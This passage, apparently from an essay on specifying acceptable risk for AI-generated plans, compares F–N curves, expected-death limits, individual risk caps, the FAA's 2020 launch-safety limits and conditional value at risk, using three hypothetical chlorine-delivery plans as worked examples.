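A plan passes if its curve stays at or below the limit for every N. The cottage and the drones pass, and the tank fails because its frequency at 1,000 deaths is a hundred times the limit. A threshold on the probability of any violation gives the opposite result.

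The exponent in the limit determines how strict it is about large accidents. With 0.01/N², an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. With 0.01/N, it only has to be ten times rarer, and the tank meets the limit.

Adding up F for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is 0.001 for each of the three plans. Limiting the curve's height at each point does not control this sum well. A plan that equals the limit of 0.01/N² at every N up to 1,000 passes, with about 0.016 expected deaths. A plan whose only possible accident kills 100 people, with a probability of 1.1 in a million, fails even though its expected deaths are about 0.00011, roughly 150 times fewer. A regulator who uses such a curve should therefore also limit expected deaths.

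F–N curves also leave out who dies. The cottage plan passes easily because it cannot kill more than one person, and the curve would look the same if the tankers went past a different cottage every day.

### Two limits at once

The licensing rules for commercial rocket launches that the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 2020 limit both the collective risk to the public and the risk to each person. The expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and no member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. Separate limits cover aircraft and people working at neighbouring launch sites.

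Both limits are needed because each rules out risks that the other allows. Under the collective limit alone, an operator could put the whole risk of 1 in 10,000 on one farmhouse. The individual limit prevents this, since at least 100 people must then share a risk of that size. But without the collective limit, a rocket could fly over a city of ten million people with ten expected casualties.

All three chlorine plans would fail the collective limit, because 0.001 expected deaths is ten times the limit. If safer equipment cut every risk to a tenth, the cottage plan would still fail the individual limit, but the drones and the tank would pass both. So the two limits together don't distinguish a thousand scattered risks from the risk of one disaster. The launch rules separately require protection against high-consequence events, which an operator can provide by being able to end the flight of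 a rocket that goes off course.

A specification for AI plans could combine the limits in a similar way:

| Limit | Cottage | Drones | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any death: 10⁻⁴ | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Individual risk: 10⁻⁵ | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Expected deaths: 0.002 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| F–N limit: 0.01/N² | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Only the drones pass all of the last three limits. That seems the fairest result, because nobody faces a large risk and no single accident can kill the whole group. A regulator who added the limit on the chance that anyone dies would rule out the drones too, leaving the town without a plan. That limit is a poor choice when many people each bear a small risk. It makes more sense to limit the chance of an event that is catastrophic by definition, such as one that kills 1,000 people, which amounts to setting one point on an F–N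 curve.

A verifier can handle the extra limits without much new theory. It can prove a bound on the risk to each person, or to each member of a group in the same position. Summing these bounds over everyone at risk gives an upper bound on expected deaths, even if the risks are not independent. The F–N limit needs a further proof for each size of accident, and these proofs depend on how the world model represents failures that affect many people at once.

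### Looking only at the worst cases

Tail-risk measures, common in finance, are another way to control large accidents. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, and it depends heavily on q. For the worst 1 in 1,000 cases, the average is about one death under every chlorine plan. For the worst 1 in a million, it is 1 death for the cottage, about 1.5 for the drones and 1,000 for the tank.

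A tail measure with a small enough q would therefore rule out the tank, and unlike an F–N limit, it summarizes the severity of the worst cases in one number. But it depends on the part of the world model that engineers can test least. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, its predictions for the worst one in a million cases may bear little resemblance to what would happen. A physical limit, such as storing less chlorine in each tank, protects without depending on an estimate of such a small probability.

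The measure also ranks the cottage plan best, since it counts victims regardless of whether the same person bears all the risk. Only the individual cap protects the cottage's resident, and it is reliable only if it covers every source of danger to her. If she lives near 20 AI systems that each add a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, every operator meets the cap, but her total risk is 2 in 10,000 a year, twice what HSE tolerates for a member of the public. The regulator would have to record in its ledger where each risk falls, and refuse a new plan from any operator whose neighbours already bear as much risk as the cap allows.
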